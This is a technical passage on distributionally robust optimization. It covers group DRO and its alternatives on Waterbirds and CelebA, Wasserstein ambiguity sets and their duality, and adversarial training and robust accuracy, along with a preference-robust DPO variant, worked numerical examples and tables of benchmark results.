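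Even a regularized network overfits small groups more than large ones. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size. At $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the term adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

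### Retraining only the last layer

The best-known alternative since these 2019 results is last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson published in 2023 as deep feature reweighting. It trains a network with ERM, then freezes all but the final linear layer and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The approach assumes that the network has already learned to detect both the bird and the background but gives the background too much weight.

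*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares the three methods. Most of its numbers for the older methods come from earlier papers.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 | 97.3 | 47.7 | 94.9 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 92.7 | 89.3 | 92.6 |
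| Last-layer retraining | 90.2 | 97.0 | 80.7 | 90.6 |

On Waterbirds, retraining one layer does about as well as group DRO on the worst group, with almost no loss in average accuracy. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy is nearly nine points lower than group DRO's. The retraining figures come from a version that uses only the training set. A balanced subset of the Waterbirds training set has at most 224 images, because the smallest of the four groups has 56.

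Other papers report very different results for the same methods. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its baselines from a 2023 benchmark and reports a worst-group accuracy for group DRO of 78.6% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA. The paper's own method penalizes the final layer for relying on features that differ between backgrounds within a class, and it reaches 91.2% and 91.4%. The two reported results for group DRO on Waterbirds differ by 12 points, which is almost as large as the gain the paper reports there. The CelebA test set also contains only 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a point. A difference of one or two points between recent methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

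Most of these comparisons use worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels to choose among models. This is easy on Waterbirds, because its validation set has as many waterbirds on land as on water. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the methods with little training data and a very strong correlation between the label and a misleading attribute, and kept the same correlation in the validation data. This left too few minority examples in the validation data to choose models and settings reliably.

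Delzer and Bender compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. In that method, a generative model edits each image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher, either a human expert or an unbiased model, then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. This can produce waterbirds on land even when the training set has none, whereas group DRO needs examples from every group. The comparison is weaker because Bender helped to develop counterfactual knowledge distillation, and because the study applied group DRO to networks that were already biased, while Sagawa and colleagues used it throughout training.

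### Where the group labels come from

Group DRO needs group labels for training and model selection, though not in deployment. Someone must work out in advance which attribute will mislead the model and record it for every example. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, point out that high accuracy on ordinary test data often hides such attributes. Delzer and Bender ran the label-dependent methods twice, once with true labels and once with labels from a tool that clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each decision. The tool worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups very small.

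Li, Liu and colleagues look for the groups in the features a network has already learned. They analyse a simple model in which each input has a core feature equal to its label, $+1$ or $-1$, and a spurious feature equal to $+B$ or $-B$, whose sign agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the examples. If $B^2(2\rho-1)>1$, the examples whose spurious feature disagrees with the label are exactly those that lie closer to the mean of the other class than to their own. This condition requires $B$ to exceed 1.05 at $\rho=0.95$ and 2.24 at $\rho=0.6$. Their method uses this split to remove the spurious feature, and on average improves worst-group accuracy by about 20% over ERM. It does not work when the spurious feature is too weak to produce the split.

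### Shift inside a group

Even with perfect group labels, the ambiguity set leaves out some shifts, because a mixture changes only how common each group is. If both normal classes move up by 1, no mixture of the original classes matches the result. Group DRO keeps the threshold at 2, and the error is 8.0%, the same as for ERM on balanced data. Small groups are the most vulnerable to such shifts, since 56 photographs show few of the ways a waterbird on land can look.

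Jo and colleagues let each group's distribution change as well. Their hierarchical ambiguity set is

$$\Big\{\sum_g q_g Q_g\ :\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}\ \text{ for every } g\Big\},$$

where the weights $q_g$ are again free. $W_\infty$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that limits how far any single piece of probability may move, instead of the average. Smaller groups have a larger radius because their samples are less reliable. Jo and colleagues measure the distance between the features that enter the network's last layer, and labels must stay the same.

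In the two-class example, suppose the training data contain 9,000 examples of the lower class and 1,000 of the upper. The radius for the upper class is three times the radius for the lower. If $\varepsilon$ allows upper-class inputs to move by 0.6 and lower-class inputs by 0.2, the adversary can raise the upper class's error at threshold 2 to 8.1%. The best threshold is 1.8, where the worst-case error is 5.5% for both classes. Group DRO had already removed the common class's advantage, and the unequal radii move the threshold further from the rare class.

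Training adds one step to the group DRO loop. Before updating the weights, the algorithm shifts the example's features in the direction that raises the loss, up to the group's radius, and uses the higher loss for the rest of the step. This minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case risk, because some of the shifted features may not correspond to any real image. To choose $\varepsilon$, Jo and colleagues order each group's examples by similarity and hold out the top or bottom fifth to simulate a shifted group. They keep the value with the best accuracy on the minority group.

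They then changed three benchmarks so that the smallest group differs between training and testing. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are ducks, grebes and other waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wear glasses only in testing. In a version of the MNIST handwritten digits where colour goes with the label, the minority digits are upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees in testing. Worst-group accuracies were:

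| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 28.0 | 89.2 | 50.3 |
| Group DRO | 65.9 | 91.7 | 59.8 |
| Hierarchical set | 71.8 | 93.7 | 72.1 |

On the original CelebA, group DRO has a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% and the hierarchical set 90.4%, so glasses lower group DRO's accuracy by about 30 points and the hierarchical set's by 18. The hierarchical set therefore avoids some of group DRO's loss, but less than half. Few of the blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the 12-point difference probably comes from a small number of photographs. The Waterbirds figures are higher than on the original benchmark only because Jo and colleagues corrected the labels of three species. With the same correction and no shift, group DRO reaches 94.1% and the hierarchical set 95.1%.

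They also trained models with a single Wasserstein ball around all the training data. At every radius they tried, worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA was well below that of the hierarchical set. A single ball of moderate size excludes target distributions made up entirely of a group with 1% of the training data, and it gives small groups no larger radius than big ones.

### Adapting tabular foundation models

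A tabular foundation model is a pretrained network that makes predictions for a new table without further training. TabPFN-3, for example, compares each new row with the table's labelled rows and divides the new row's attention among them. The probability of a class is the total share of attention given to rows with that label. When some groups are rare, new rows from those groups may give most of their attention to rows from other groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reports a simulation with two groups of 45% and two of 5%, in which a typical row from a rare group gave only 23% of its attention to its own group.

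They retrained a small component that controls how attention is distributed and has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. They trained it with group DRO, estimating the groups by clustering the model's internal representations within each class, so neither training nor model selection required group labels. In the simulation, attention to the row's own group rose to 56%.

Averaged over five benchmarks, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and mean accuracy over groups rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. Training the same parameters with ERM gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.3%, so the gain comes from the objective. The adaptation took 24 seconds per result, compared with 214 for ordinary fine-tuning of the model. Some of the improvement probably comes from class balance, because every test group combines an attribute with a label, and a model that favours the common label does badly on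 all groups with the rare one.

Gains were smaller on income data from the American Community Survey. Kim and colleagues report that adaptation within three states raised average worst-group accuracy from 66.8% to 71.1%, but in Massachusetts it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. Estimated groups may differ from the groups whose accuracy is of concern.

### Preference data with three levels of shift

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where an annotator has marked the better one. The loss on a pair is $\log(1+e^{-M})$, where the margin $M$ measures how much more the model favours the better response than a reference model does. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) builds an ambiguity set for DPO with three levels, each with its own radius. The adversary may change the proportions of the groups, shift the numerical representation of each prompt,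 and flip a share $\rho$ of the preferences.

The last level has a simple solution. Flipping a preference changes the sign of $M$, and since $\log(1+e^{M})=\log(1+e^{-M})+M$, it raises the loss by exactly $M$. The adversary flips as many preferences as it may when $M$ is positive and none when it is negative, which gives the loss

$$\log(1+e^{-M})+\rho\max(M,0).$$

Under ordinary DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss. For $\rho$ below one half, the robust loss is lowest at a margin of $M=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is 4.6 at $\rho=0.01$ and 2.9 at $\rho=0.05$. Training on the robust loss therefore doesn't push the model to become extremely confident about a preference that might be wrong.

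Jian and Yang tested the method on preference data about emotions, with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group in predicting preferences, with each level alone and all three together:

| Method | No shift | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Group level only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
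| Preference level only | 78.3 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| Prompt level only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| TPO, all levels | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

Most of the gain comes from the prompt level. The group level adds less than a point to DPO even under group shift, perhaps because the groups are six clusters of similar texts rather than people with different preferences. TPO's largest advantage over DPO appears with no shift at all, so it acts partly as ordinary regularization. Jian and Yang created the shifts artificially by changing the proportions of the clusters, replacing words in the prompts with synonyms, and blending two reward functions to alter the preferences.

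They also trained Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters on general preference data and evaluated them on six standard tests. With $\rho=0.005$, the largest model scored 79.6 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, compared with 75.4 for DPO. On each of the other five tests, the two scores differed by at most 1.2 points.

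## Sets that move the data: Wasserstein balls

Reweighting examples or groups never produces an input that the training data lack. Ambiguity sets built on the Wasserstein distance do allow new inputs, at a cost that grows with their distance from the old ones. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain the distance with two piles of dirt. A transport plan fixes how much dirt goes from each place to each other place, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. Monge studied the problem in 1781, and Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

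$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\,\|x-x'\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all plans that start from $P$ and end at $Q$. A higher order $p$ makes long moves count for more. At order $\infty$, only the longest move in the plan counts.

Suppose three training inputs lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, each with probability 1/3, and a second distribution puts probability 1/3 on each of 1, 3 and 5. One plan moves 0 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 5. Another leaves the inputs at 1 and 3 in place and moves the input at 0 to 5. Both plans have an average move of 5/3, the smallest possible, so the order-1 distance is 1.67. At order 2, the root-mean-square move is 1.73 for the plan with three short moves and 2.89 for the plan with one long move, so the distance is 1.73. At order $\infty$, the distance is 2. The KL divergence of the second distribution from the sample is infinite.

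A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.001 around the training sample allows every input to move by 0.001, which no KL ball allows. A large enough Wasserstein ball also contains the source distribution, and the next section discusses how large it must be.

In classification, the cost must also cover labels, and a common choice is to add a fixed cost $\kappa$ for changing a label. Many papers set $\kappa = \infty$, which fixes the labels and therefore the class proportions. The rest of this section also uses $\kappa = \infty$ unless it gives a finite value.

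### A price on movement

The adversary's problem again has a dual with a single price. For a ball of order $p$,

$$\sup_{W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\delta}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_x\big[\ell(x,y_i)-\lambda\|x-x_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

Each training input moves to the point where its loss minus a $\lambda$-weighted penalty for moving is greatest. This replaces the search over all distributions with $n$ separate searches over inputs and one over $\lambda$.

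Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove this in two steps. They first replace the limit on transport cost with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit. A transport plan must start from the training sample but may end anywhere, so the adversary can then choose the best destination for each input separately. This gives the average of suprema in the formula.

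For a fixed budget $b=\delta^p$, let $V(b)$ be the worst-case risk over distributions whose transport cost is at most $b$. This function is concave because an equal mixture of two distributions has the average of their expected losses and a transport cost no greater than the average of theirs. At any positive budget, a concave function equals the lowest of its tangent lines, and the tangent with slope $\lambda$ is $\lambda b$ plus the average of suprema. Minimizing over $\lambda$ therefore gives the dual, and the best $\lambda$ is the rate at which the worst-case risk rises with the budget.

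According to a later survey by Kuhn and colleagues, early work on balls around the sample assumed finitely many possible outcomes. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) was among the papers that removed this assumption, and it showed how to compute worst-case distributions by solving a finite convex program. Its proof required losses made of concave pieces. Zhang and colleagues need only a technical condition that allows the supremum and the expectation to be swapped.

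The dual can fail at a radius of zero. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a single training input at 0, with a loss of 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The ordinary risk is 0, but the worst-case risk is 1 at any positive radius, because moving the input any distance raises the loss to 1.

### Robustness as a penalty on the weights

For linear models, the dual often reduces to a familiar formula. Let the model score an input $x$ by $w\cdot x$, and let the loss be $L(M)$, where $M=y\,w\cdot x$ is the margin and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The hinge loss $\max(0,1-M)$ and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-M})$ both have this form. Both are convex in $M$ and fall by at most one unit per unit of margin.

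Take the ball of order 1. Moving an input by a distance $d$ changes the margin by at most $d\,\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures the move. If the price $\lambda$ is at least $\|w\|_*$, no move pays for itself, and every input stays where it is. If the price is lower, a long enough move gains more than it costs, and the gain has no limit. The best price is therefore exactly $\|w\|_*$, and the worst-case risk is

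$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(y_i\,w\cdot x_i)+\delta\,\|w\|_*.$$

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove this equivalence for the hinge loss, a smoothed version of it, and the logistic loss. Practitioners had long used the penalty against overfitting, and the equivalence shows that its strength is the radius of the ball. The penalty's form depends on how the adversary's moves are measured. Measuring them by Euclidean length makes the penalty the Euclidean length of $w$, while measuring them by the largest change in any one coordinate makes it the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso. The usual support vector machine penalizes the squared Euclidean length instead, but for every radius, some strength of the squared penalty gives the same classifier.

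Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the adversary can approach the worst case in this formula by moving a vanishing share of one training example extremely far away. With a radius of 0.1, it could move a thousandth of the data by 100 units, or a millionth by 100,000. Either move uses the full radius and raises the average loss by nearly the same amount, whichever example the adversary chooses. The penalty therefore does not depend on how many training inputs lie close to the boundary.

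The equality also requires that inputs can lie anywhere in space. Pixel values have a limited range, so for images the formula gives only an upper bound on the worst-case risk. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) gives a lower bound. It places a ball of the same radius around each training example, finds the worst case in each ball, and averages the results. This average is a lower bound because if no example moves farther than the radius, the whole sample stays within the Wasserstein ball.

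A finite $\kappa$ lets the adversary change labels as well. As with flipped preferences in DPO, flipping a label raises the logistic loss by $M$, but here $\lambda\kappa$ is subtracted from the adversary's objective. When $\lambda=\|w\|_*$, flipping therefore raises the objective only for correctly classified inputs that lie further than $\kappa$ from the boundary. Robust training then also discourages extreme confidence. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that using the usual penalties, which correspond to an infinite $\kappa$, means assuming that the labels contain no errors, which they consider untenable in most applications.

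### Adversarial training

A neural network has no single weight vector, and its loss can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others. Adversarial training avoids the problem by limiting each move separately. At order $\infty$, every input may move by up to $\delta$ and none may move further, so the worst-case risk is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{\|u\|\le\delta}\ \ell(x_i+u,y_i).$$

Madry and colleagues identified this objective as the one behind the usual methods of training networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a misclassification. For a linear model, the loss on each example becomes $L(M_i-\delta\|w\|_*)$. This shift hardly changes a logistic model's loss on an example with a large margin, whereas the ball of order 1 adds $\delta\|w\|_*$ to the average loss whatever the margins are.

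*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) proves that classical robust optimization, which perturbs data points directly, can approximate to any accuracy the distributionally robust problem over a Wasserstein ball around a sample.

The inner supremum is the hard part to compute for a network. The fast gradient method approximates it with one step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and projected gradient methods take several smaller steps. Neither is guaranteed to find the worst input. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) shows that finding it is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero.

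Their alternative is to fix the price and let the radius follow from it. They use the squared length of a move as its cost and choose a price $\gamma$. If the slope of the loss changes gradually and $\gamma$ is large enough, the cost curves upwards faster than the loss can. The difference then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example.
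2. Starting from its input, take a few gradient steps that increase the loss minus $\gamma$ times the cost, keeping the label.
3. Update the network's parameters using the gradient of the loss at the new input.

In the two-class example, a logistic model with the correct odds gives a lower-class input at $x$ a loss of $\log(1+e^{4x-8})$, whose second derivative is at most 4. If the transport cost is half the squared distance, the penalized loss has a single peak for any multiplier on that cost above 4. With a multiplier of 8, a lower-class input at 0 moves by 0.0002, an input at 1 by 0.009, and an input at the threshold of 2 by 0.42. An input at 3 moves furthest, by 0.50, but the model already misclassifies it, so the move raises the logistic loss without adding a classification error.

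The average cost of these moves gives the radius at which the model's robustness has been computed, in squared-distance units. Sinha and colleagues also prove a bound for other radii. With high probability, the worst-case risk around the source distribution, at a transport budget of $\rho$, is at most

$$\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_x\big[\ell(x,y_i)-\gamma\,c(x,x_i)\big]+\epsilon_n,$$

where $c$ is the cost and $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. They caution that $\epsilon_n$ may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications because it depends on the size of the model class, and they leave it out when they plot the bound.

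On MNIST, they compared their method with ERM and three other forms of adversarial training. All five networks had a test accuracy of at least 99%. Under small attacks, every form of adversarial training made fewer errors than ERM, and the penalty method made the fewest. Under large attacks, it did worse than the other adversarial methods. A large radius requires a small penalty for moving the data, and then the loss minus the penalty may have several peaks and the guarantee no longer applies. Even with the penalty they used in training, the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training images. The method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training.

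### Counting errors is a knapsack problem

All these results concern losses that change gradually. Under the zero-one loss, an input has only two sensible destinations. It can stay where it is, or it can move to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. Let $d_i$ be the distance to that input, with $d_i=0$ if the classifier already gets example $i$ wrong. The dual for the ball of order 1 is then

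$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\delta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\,1-\lambda d_i)\Big\}.$$

In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) recognize the adversary's problem as a fractional knapsack. The adversary chooses how much probability $v_i$, between $0$ and $1/n$, to move from each example across the boundary, maximizing $\sum_i v_i$ subject to $\sum_i d_iv_i\le\delta$. Every unit of probability is worth the same, so the best strategy is to start with the inputs nearest the boundary and continue outwards until the budget $\delta$ runs out.

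If the earlier training inputs at 0, 1 and 3 all belong to the lower class and the threshold is at 4, their distances from it are 4, 3 and 1. With a radius of 0.5, the adversary first moves the whole input at 3. This moves a probability of 1/3 over a distance of 1, which uses up 1/3 and leaves 1/6. The remaining 1/6 is enough to move a probability of 1/18 from the input at 1 over its distance of 3. The worst-case error is $1/3+1/18$, or 39%.

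For the two normal classes, take the source distribution itself as the centre, with the threshold at 2. The classes are mirror images of each other, so it is enough to consider the lower one. The adversary moves every correctly classified input within some distance $s$ of the threshold. The error is then the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $2-s$, which is 10% when $2-s=1.282$. With $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the standard normal density and cumulative distribution, the cost is

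$$\int_{1.282}^{2}(2-z)\,\varphi(z)\,dz=2\big[\Phi(2)-\Phi(1.282)\big]-\big[\varphi(1.282)-\varphi(2)\big]=0.1545-0.1215=0.033.$$

A radius of 0.033, one thirtieth of a standard deviation, therefore raises the error from 2.3% to 10%. The adversary moves 7.7% of the inputs by 0.43 on average and leaves all the others alone. The order of the distance makes a large difference:

| Order | Radius at which the error reaches 10% | Radius at which it reaches 50% |
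|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| ∞ | 0.72 | 2.00 |

At one extreme, a radius of 0.72 limits every move separately, and the error is 10%. At the other, it limits only the average move, so the adversary can raise the error to 55% by moving distant inputs less and others more.

If both classes in the example move up by 1, the resulting distribution lies at distance 1 from the source. A ball of order 1 needs a radius of at least 1 to contain it, and at that radius the worst-case error of the threshold at 2 is 68%, although its error on the moved distribution is only 8.0%. A classifier that always gives the same label would have an error of 50% at every radius, so DRO with this ball would select it over the threshold at 2.

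### What the ball does to the boundary

Hu and colleagues showed that the worst-case error over an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error. The worst-case error over a Wasserstein ball can rank them differently because it also depends on how close the correctly classified inputs lie to the decision boundary.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that for a small enough radius $\delta$, the robust classifier has the fewest possible training errors and, among the classifiers with that many errors, the largest margin. The margin here is the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified input. If the lowest training error is $\rho^*$ and the largest margin is $\gamma^*$, the worst-case error is $\rho^*+\delta/\gamma^*$. If every move is limited separately instead, the solution need not have the largest margin, because when the classes are separable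 and the limit is smaller than $\gamma^*$, any classifier whose margin exceeds the limit is optimal.

But for $n$ equally weighted examples, the theorem requires a radius below $\gamma^*/n$, which is tiny for a large sample, especially if the classes overlap and the margin is small. For larger radii, Ho-Nguyen and Wright connect the problem to the conditional value at risk. The worst-case error at radius $\delta$ is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the closest share $\alpha$ of the data lies at an average distance of at least $\delta/\alpha$ from the boundary. In the two-class example, the closest 10% of inputs lie 0.33 from the boundary on average, counting misclassified inputs as distance 0. Since $0.033/0.10=0.33$, the worst-case error at a radius of 0.033 is at most 10%.

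With balanced classes, symmetry keeps the best threshold at 2 for a radius of 0.033. If 90% of the examples come from the lower class instead, ERM puts the threshold at 2.55, and the order-1 ball of the same radius moves it to about 2.78. Most of the inputs within the adversary's reach at 2.55 belong to the common class, and a higher threshold protects them. The worst-case error falls slightly, from 7.2% to 7.0%, but the ordinary error on the rare class rises from 7.3% to 11.1%. Group DRO moved the threshold the other way, to 2. Sinha and colleagues saw the same effect as with the ball on artificial data, where 70% of the examples belonged to a class surrounded by the other. Their method pushed the boundary outwards, towards the rarer class.

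The zero-one loss has an advantage with mislabelled data. An example on the wrong side of the boundary counts as one error however far away it lies, so the adversary gains nothing by moving it further. For linear classifiers, Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that DRO with this loss amounts to minimizing a ramp loss plus a penalty on the weights. The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin grows and never exceeds 1. In their experiments with mislabelled points, it was more robust than the hinge loss, which keeps growing as a point moves further onto the wrong side. The ramp loss is not convex, but standard descent methods appeared to find the global minimum in their experiments. They prove that the problem has only one stationary point for a class of spherically symmetric distributions.

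### Cross-entropy can prefer the less robust classifier

Networks train on surrogates such as cross-entropy, but a lower worst-case surrogate loss does not always mean fewer worst-case errors, as Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. They define robust accuracy as a classifier's accuracy under the worst distribution in the ball. They show that a loss ranks every pair of classifiers the same way as robust accuracy, for every training sample and every positive radius, only if it is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss plus a constant that may depend on the label. The result holds for Wasserstein distances of every order from 1 to $\infty$, so it covers ordinary adversarial training.

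Cross-entropy fails because its value varies among correct answers. With two classes, the loss is near zero for a confident correct answer and just under $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ for a barely correct one. It is only slightly higher for a barely wrong answer. A classifier can therefore offset many narrow errors with confident correct answers elsewhere.

Le and colleagues show that the classifier with the lower worst-case cross-entropy can have a much higher worst-case error. At any radius, there is a training sample and a pair of classifiers for which this error is as close to 100% as desired, while the other classifier makes no errors under any distribution in the ball.

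The construction needs only one training input, at 0, and a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius 0.1. Classifier A is right everywhere with a loss of 0.01, except at the input 0.105, where it is barely wrong and has a loss of 0.694. The adversary can move 95% of the probability there, since $0.95\times0.105\approx0.1$. A's worst-case error is then 95%, and its worst-case cross-entropy is $0.05\times0.01+0.95\times0.694\approx0.66$. Classifier B is barely right everywhere, with a loss of 0.69. It never makes an error, but its worst-case cross-entropy of 0.69 is higher than A's.

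Neither classifier resembles a trained network. A's score jumps at a single point, while a network's score usually changes more gradually, and B's probabilities are useless. The ranking theorem also holds without an ambiguity set, so the mismatch is partly a general feature of surrogate losses that robust training does not remove. Because the theorems compare arbitrary pairs of classifiers, they do not show whether the classifier with the lowest worst-case cross-entropy has a low worst-case error. For ordinary training, Le and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ben-David and colleagues that the linear classifier minimizing a convex surrogate can have an error close to 100% even if another linear classifier has almost none.

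Le and colleagues also looked for reversed rankings among trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared one network with eight others on the full test set. One of the eight had higher robust accuracy than the reference network but also higher worst-case cross-entropy, at all three orders they tried. They could produce a reversal for every pair by choosing a single photograph as the whole dataset. The two measures can therefore disagree on ordinary test data, but eight comparisons are too few to show how often.

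### Robust accuracy on photographs

The same paper measures robust accuracy directly for 18 published networks, ten on CIFAR-10 and four each on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 100 and 1,000 classes. The distance between two images is the largest change in any pixel value. The radius is 8/255 of the full range for the CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of one small network on each dataset, under the most damaging distribution that any of the tested searches found:

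| Dataset | Unchanged images | Every move limited (order ∞) | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6 | 55.5 | 25.2 | 12.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5 | 27.7 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | 52.9 | 25.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Larger networks did better but followed the same pattern. The best CIFAR-10 network scored 93.7% on unchanged images, 73.8% with every move limited (order ∞), 42.6% at order 2 and 28.5% at order 1. One CIFAR-10 network scored 94.8% on unchanged images and 0% at all three orders.

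As with the two normal classes, an adversary that can share its budget among examples does much more damage than one that must limit every move. A good score in a standard adversarial test therefore does not imply a good score over a ball of order 1 or 2 with the same radius. The true robust accuracies may be lower still, because the search finds nearby misclassified images but does not guarantee that they are the nearest. An earlier attack moved the whole weight of each photograph to one altered version. Le and colleagues also chose how to divide the weight (the knapsack step), which reduced accuracy at order 2 by a further 6 to 15 points on these three networks.

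### From a bound on the loss to a bound on errors

A guarantee in surrogate loss still limits the number of errors. Every error has a cross-entropy of at least $\log2$, so on every distribution in the ball

$$\text{error}\ \le\ \frac{\text{worst-case cross-entropy}}{\log 2}.$$

A certificate such as that of Sinha and colleagues therefore bounds the error rate, but it rules out an error of 50% only if the certified cross-entropy is below 0.35.

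The two-class example shows how loose the bound can be. The logistic model with the correct odds has an average cross-entropy of 0.060 and a slope of 4. At an order-1 radius of 0.033, the penalty formula gives a worst-case cross-entropy of $0.060+0.033\times4=0.192$, which bounds the error at 28%. The exact worst-case error, given by the knapsack, is 10%. Robust training with the same radius reduces the slope to about 2.2 and the worst-case cross-entropy to 0.151, so the bound falls to 22%. But the threshold is still 2, so the model makes the same errors as before on every distribution, and its worst-case error remains 10%.

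For a linear classifier, the distance from each input to the boundary has a simple formula, so the knapsack can replace the surrogate bound. For a deep network, computing these distances exactly is usually too hard, so a surrogate certificate bounds the worst-case error from above and a search like that of Le and colleagues bounds it from below.

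## Choosing the centre, shape and size of the set

A guarantee over an ambiguity set helps in deployment only if the target distribution lies inside the set. Whether it does depends on the nominal distribution at the centre, the kinds of change the set allows, and the radius. Enlarging the set includes more possible targets, but it also raises the worst-case risk and can make the robust model perform worse on deployment data.

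### A radius that contains the source

Suppose there is no shift, and the ball around the training sample only has to contain the source distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* derives a sufficient radius for the order-1 Wasserstein ball from a concentration bound by Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. For large $n$ it is

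$$\delta_n=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/\max(d,2)},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the data. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on the tails of the source, which must fall off faster than exponentially. Two dimensions are a special case. The corresponding bound on the average distance, which *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates, then has an extra factor of $\log(1+n)$. In higher dimensions the radius shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. A better proof would not help, because Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, show that the distance itself shrinks at exactly this rate.

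The reason is geometric. Let the source be uniform on a cube with sides of length 1, and measure the distance between two inputs by their largest difference in any coordinate. The inputs within $r$ of a training example then form a cube of side $2r$, so at most a share $n(2r)^d$ of the source lies within $r$ of any of the $n$ examples. A transport plan has to carry all of the source's probability to training examples, so the Wasserstein distance is at least the average distance to the nearest one. Working out that average gives a lower limit of $\frac{d}{d+1}\cdot\frac12 n^{-1/d}$:

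| Training examples | Lower limit, d = 2 | Lower limit, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.0033 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00033 | 0.43 |

In 100 dimensions, a million examples represent the cube hardly better than one example at its centre. Kuhn and colleagues point out that, at order 1, halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as many examples. That is 4 times as many for $d=2$ and about $10^{30}$ times as many for $d=100$.

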